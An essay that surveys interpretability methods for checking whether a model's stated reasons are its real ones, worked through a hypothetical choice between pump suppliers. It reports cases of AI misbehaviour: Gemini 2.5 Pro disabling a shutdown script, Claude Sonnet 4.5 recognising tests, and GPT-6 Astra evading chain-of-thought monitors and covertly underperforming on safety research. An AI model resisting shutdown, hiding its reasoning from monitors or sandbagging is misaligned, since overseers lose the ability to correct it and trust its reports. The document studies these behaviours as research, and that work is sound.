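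Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the results in *Position* by arguing that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. Circuit tracing is mostly used for discovery, so finding that SAEs perform worse than probes isn't a direct test of it. The finding still matters, because a graph can't include a concept that the probe finds and the features miss.

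The DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends a general policy of "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before anything more complex. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activity or subtracting one.

In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that its reasoning was confused about how to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

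Another example did require examining the model's internals. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that SAEs did no better than this simple direction.

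The DeepMind team says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can make graphs easily. The disagreement is mainly about whether to train transcoders before simpler methods have failed. The shutdown case was easy to explain by reading the chain of thought, because Gemini wrote down the source of its confusion and the researchers could test this explanation by changing one instruction.

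### Doubts that mechanistic explanation is possible

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott make the broadest case against the whole approach, arguing that AI models are complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so any description short enough for a person to grasp would leave out rare cases, and these often carry the risks.

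Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that planners should assume mechanistic interpretability "will not work out", and they would shift effort to methods that read and change patterns of activity across many neurons.

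Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues against the general claim that meaningful interpretability is impossible. Potts reasons that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. But Potts concedes that interpretability has no success story in AI safety yet, and that most gains there seem to have come from behavioural tests, changes to training and good software design. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more directly that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

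Potts's reply only partly answers the objection, because being able to inspect every operation in a model doesn't make the explanation any shorter. But the objection is much stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one decision. For example, the Dallas graph describes a few steps behind one answer and leaves nearly all of Haiku unexplained. A decision at the end of a long trace is harder to explain because it may depend on thousands of earlier tokens.

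### Checking a stated reason

Suppose a model has to recommend one of two suppliers of hospital pumps. The prompt gives prices, delivery times and failure rates, and mentions that the user's manager prefers supplier B. The model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning that never mention the manager, then recommends B and gives its pumps' lower failure rate as the reason. Did the manager's preference influence the recommendation, or was it based only on the failure rate?

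A first test is to run the prompt many times with and without the remark about the manager. If the model recommends B in 90% of runs with the remark and 50% without it, the remark clearly matters. Suppose also that the remark never changes a recommendation from B to something else. Then about 40 of every 100 runs with the remark recommend B because of it, and another 50 would have recommended B anyway. But we can't tell from this test which group our trace belongs to.

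On the pragmatic view, this may be enough. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know that a manager's opinion can sway it, and the deletion test establishes that without any access to the model's internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably add that there may be no single real reason, only many small influences. Someone investigating this particular recommendation still needs more, and each method would contribute something different:

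| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Which reasons did the model write down? |
| Linear probe | Does the model's activity at this point predict something we have labelled? |
| Activation-to-text method | How does a language model describe this activity? |
| Jacobian lens | Which words does this activity make the model more likely to say, now or later? |
| Attribution graph | Which internal steps led to this output? |

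### When the written reasoning reveals less

We could see the comparison of failure rates by reading the trace. A sentence there about pleasing the manager would be strong evidence of another motive, but its absence would show little. Sentence-level attribution could show that the comparison influenced the recommendation, but not whether the model compared failure rates because they favoured B.

OpenAI's latest models make this gap more serious. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI means that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than those of earlier models.

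Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. In some successful simulated attacks, it used tools without writing any reasoning.

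These results don't show that Astra routinely hides its reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

However, Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI says the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi describes a separate investigation in which OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, usually with no obvious decision to do so in its chain of thought.

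Evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable as the written reasoning becomes less informative, because a model has to compute its answer whether or not it writes down the steps. In a post quoted by The Stack, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak says that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". The company is investigating ways to monitor internal activity instead. That strengthens the case for internal methods in general, but probing takes the fewest resources of these methods, fewer than circuit tracing.

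Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. If a model did more computation between written tokens, readers would see less of its reasoning in the text, but the paths in an attribution graph would also be longer.

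### Probes and descriptions in words

In the pumps example, researchers could train a probe to predict the final recommendation and apply it at every token, which takes little compute even for 5,000 tokens. If the probe confidently predicted B before the model wrote its comparison of the failure rates, that comparison might be a justification for a choice already made. Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to find such early answers in other models, as did Cox and colleagues.

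The timing wouldn't settle the question, because the failure rates are in the prompt and the model could have compared them internally before writing anything. A second probe could be trained to detect deference to the manager, but this would take labelled examples of recommendations made out of deference, which is the problem Marks described. Even an accurate probe might detect only that the model had represented the manager's preference, whether or not that preference affected its choice.

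Activation-to-text methods have a language model describe activations in words, so researchers don't need to choose a concept in advance. Here, the description might be "the assistant wants to agree with the manager". The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests querying models in natural language, partly because neurons and SAE features are often hard to interpret.

It is hard to know where that description came from. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that researchers can't trace its description to a particular part of the activity. If the describing model can infer the prompt from the activity, its description may be only a guess that an assistant would want to please a manager. A useful control would be to have another model write the same description from the text alone. If the two descriptions matched, the activity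 would have added little.

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs neither labels nor a second model in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they introduce the Jacobian lens, which translates activity at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

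$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts so that $J_\ell$ captures the activity's general effect on what the model is disposed to say, rather than its effect in one prompt. The model's usual output step then turns $J_\ell h_\ell$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

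The words the lens shows need not appear in the prompt or the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In safety tests, it showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the output didn't mention them. It also sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

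These words describe a part of the model's activity that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiments, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when the J-space was suppressed, but it lost its more complex reasoning. So these representations affect how the model reasons, at least on the tasks the team tested.

The lens would suit a long trace because the same matrix works for every token at a layer. In the pumps example, finding "manager" right after the remark would mean little, but if "agree" or "boss" appeared while the model was writing about failure rates, researchers could suppress the directions for those words to see whether the recommendation changed.

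The lens would miss much else. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although the researchers describe extensions to phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. If the model favoured B through an automatic bias that it couldn't put into words, the lens might show nothing.

### What a circuit would add

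Suppose the deletion test shows that the remark matters, a probe predicts B early in the trace, and the lens shows "agree". The remark could still have acted in several ways. It might have led the model to choose B and then look for a justification, in which case the stated reason was not the real one. It might have drawn attention to B's failure rate, which then persuaded the model, in which case the stated reason was real. Or both reasons might have pushed the model towards B at once, just as the two-step route and the shortcut both contributed to the answer in the Dallas example. The stated reason would then be real but incomplete.

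A circuit could help distinguish these cases, because it shows what each step drew on. In Haiku's cosine problem, the graph connected the user's suggested answer to the false intermediate value, a link that a probe or a list of words could not have shown. For the pumps, researchers could use the probe to find where the prediction of B rises sharply and then trace back from there. Lindsey and colleagues propose this as one extension of circuit tracing, starting from a probe's output instead of a token. QK attributions might show whether the remark changed which facts the model attended to. They would then need to suppress each route separately and check whether the recommendation changed.

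A graph could also reveal a bias that isn't in the prompt. If training had biased the model toward B's brand, there would be no remark to delete and no reason to train a probe for the bias. The lens might show the brand's name, but that would be weak evidence because the name already appears throughout the text. A graph could show brand features contributing to the recommendation independently of the failure rates.

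All of this depends on a graph that researchers can't yet reliably build for 5,000 tokens. Error nodes or pruning could also hide the decisive path, so failing to find a path from the manager's remark wouldn't show that the remark had no influence on the model's output.

The graph might even support Hendrycks and Hiscott. If its dozen strongest paths carried only a tenth of the influence on the recommendation, and thousands of weak paths carried the rest, researchers could not give a short account of the recommendation. Before concluding this, they would have to rule out that the transcoder had split a few strong paths into many weak ones. If it hadn't, the 90% and 50% figures from the deletion test might be the best explanation available.
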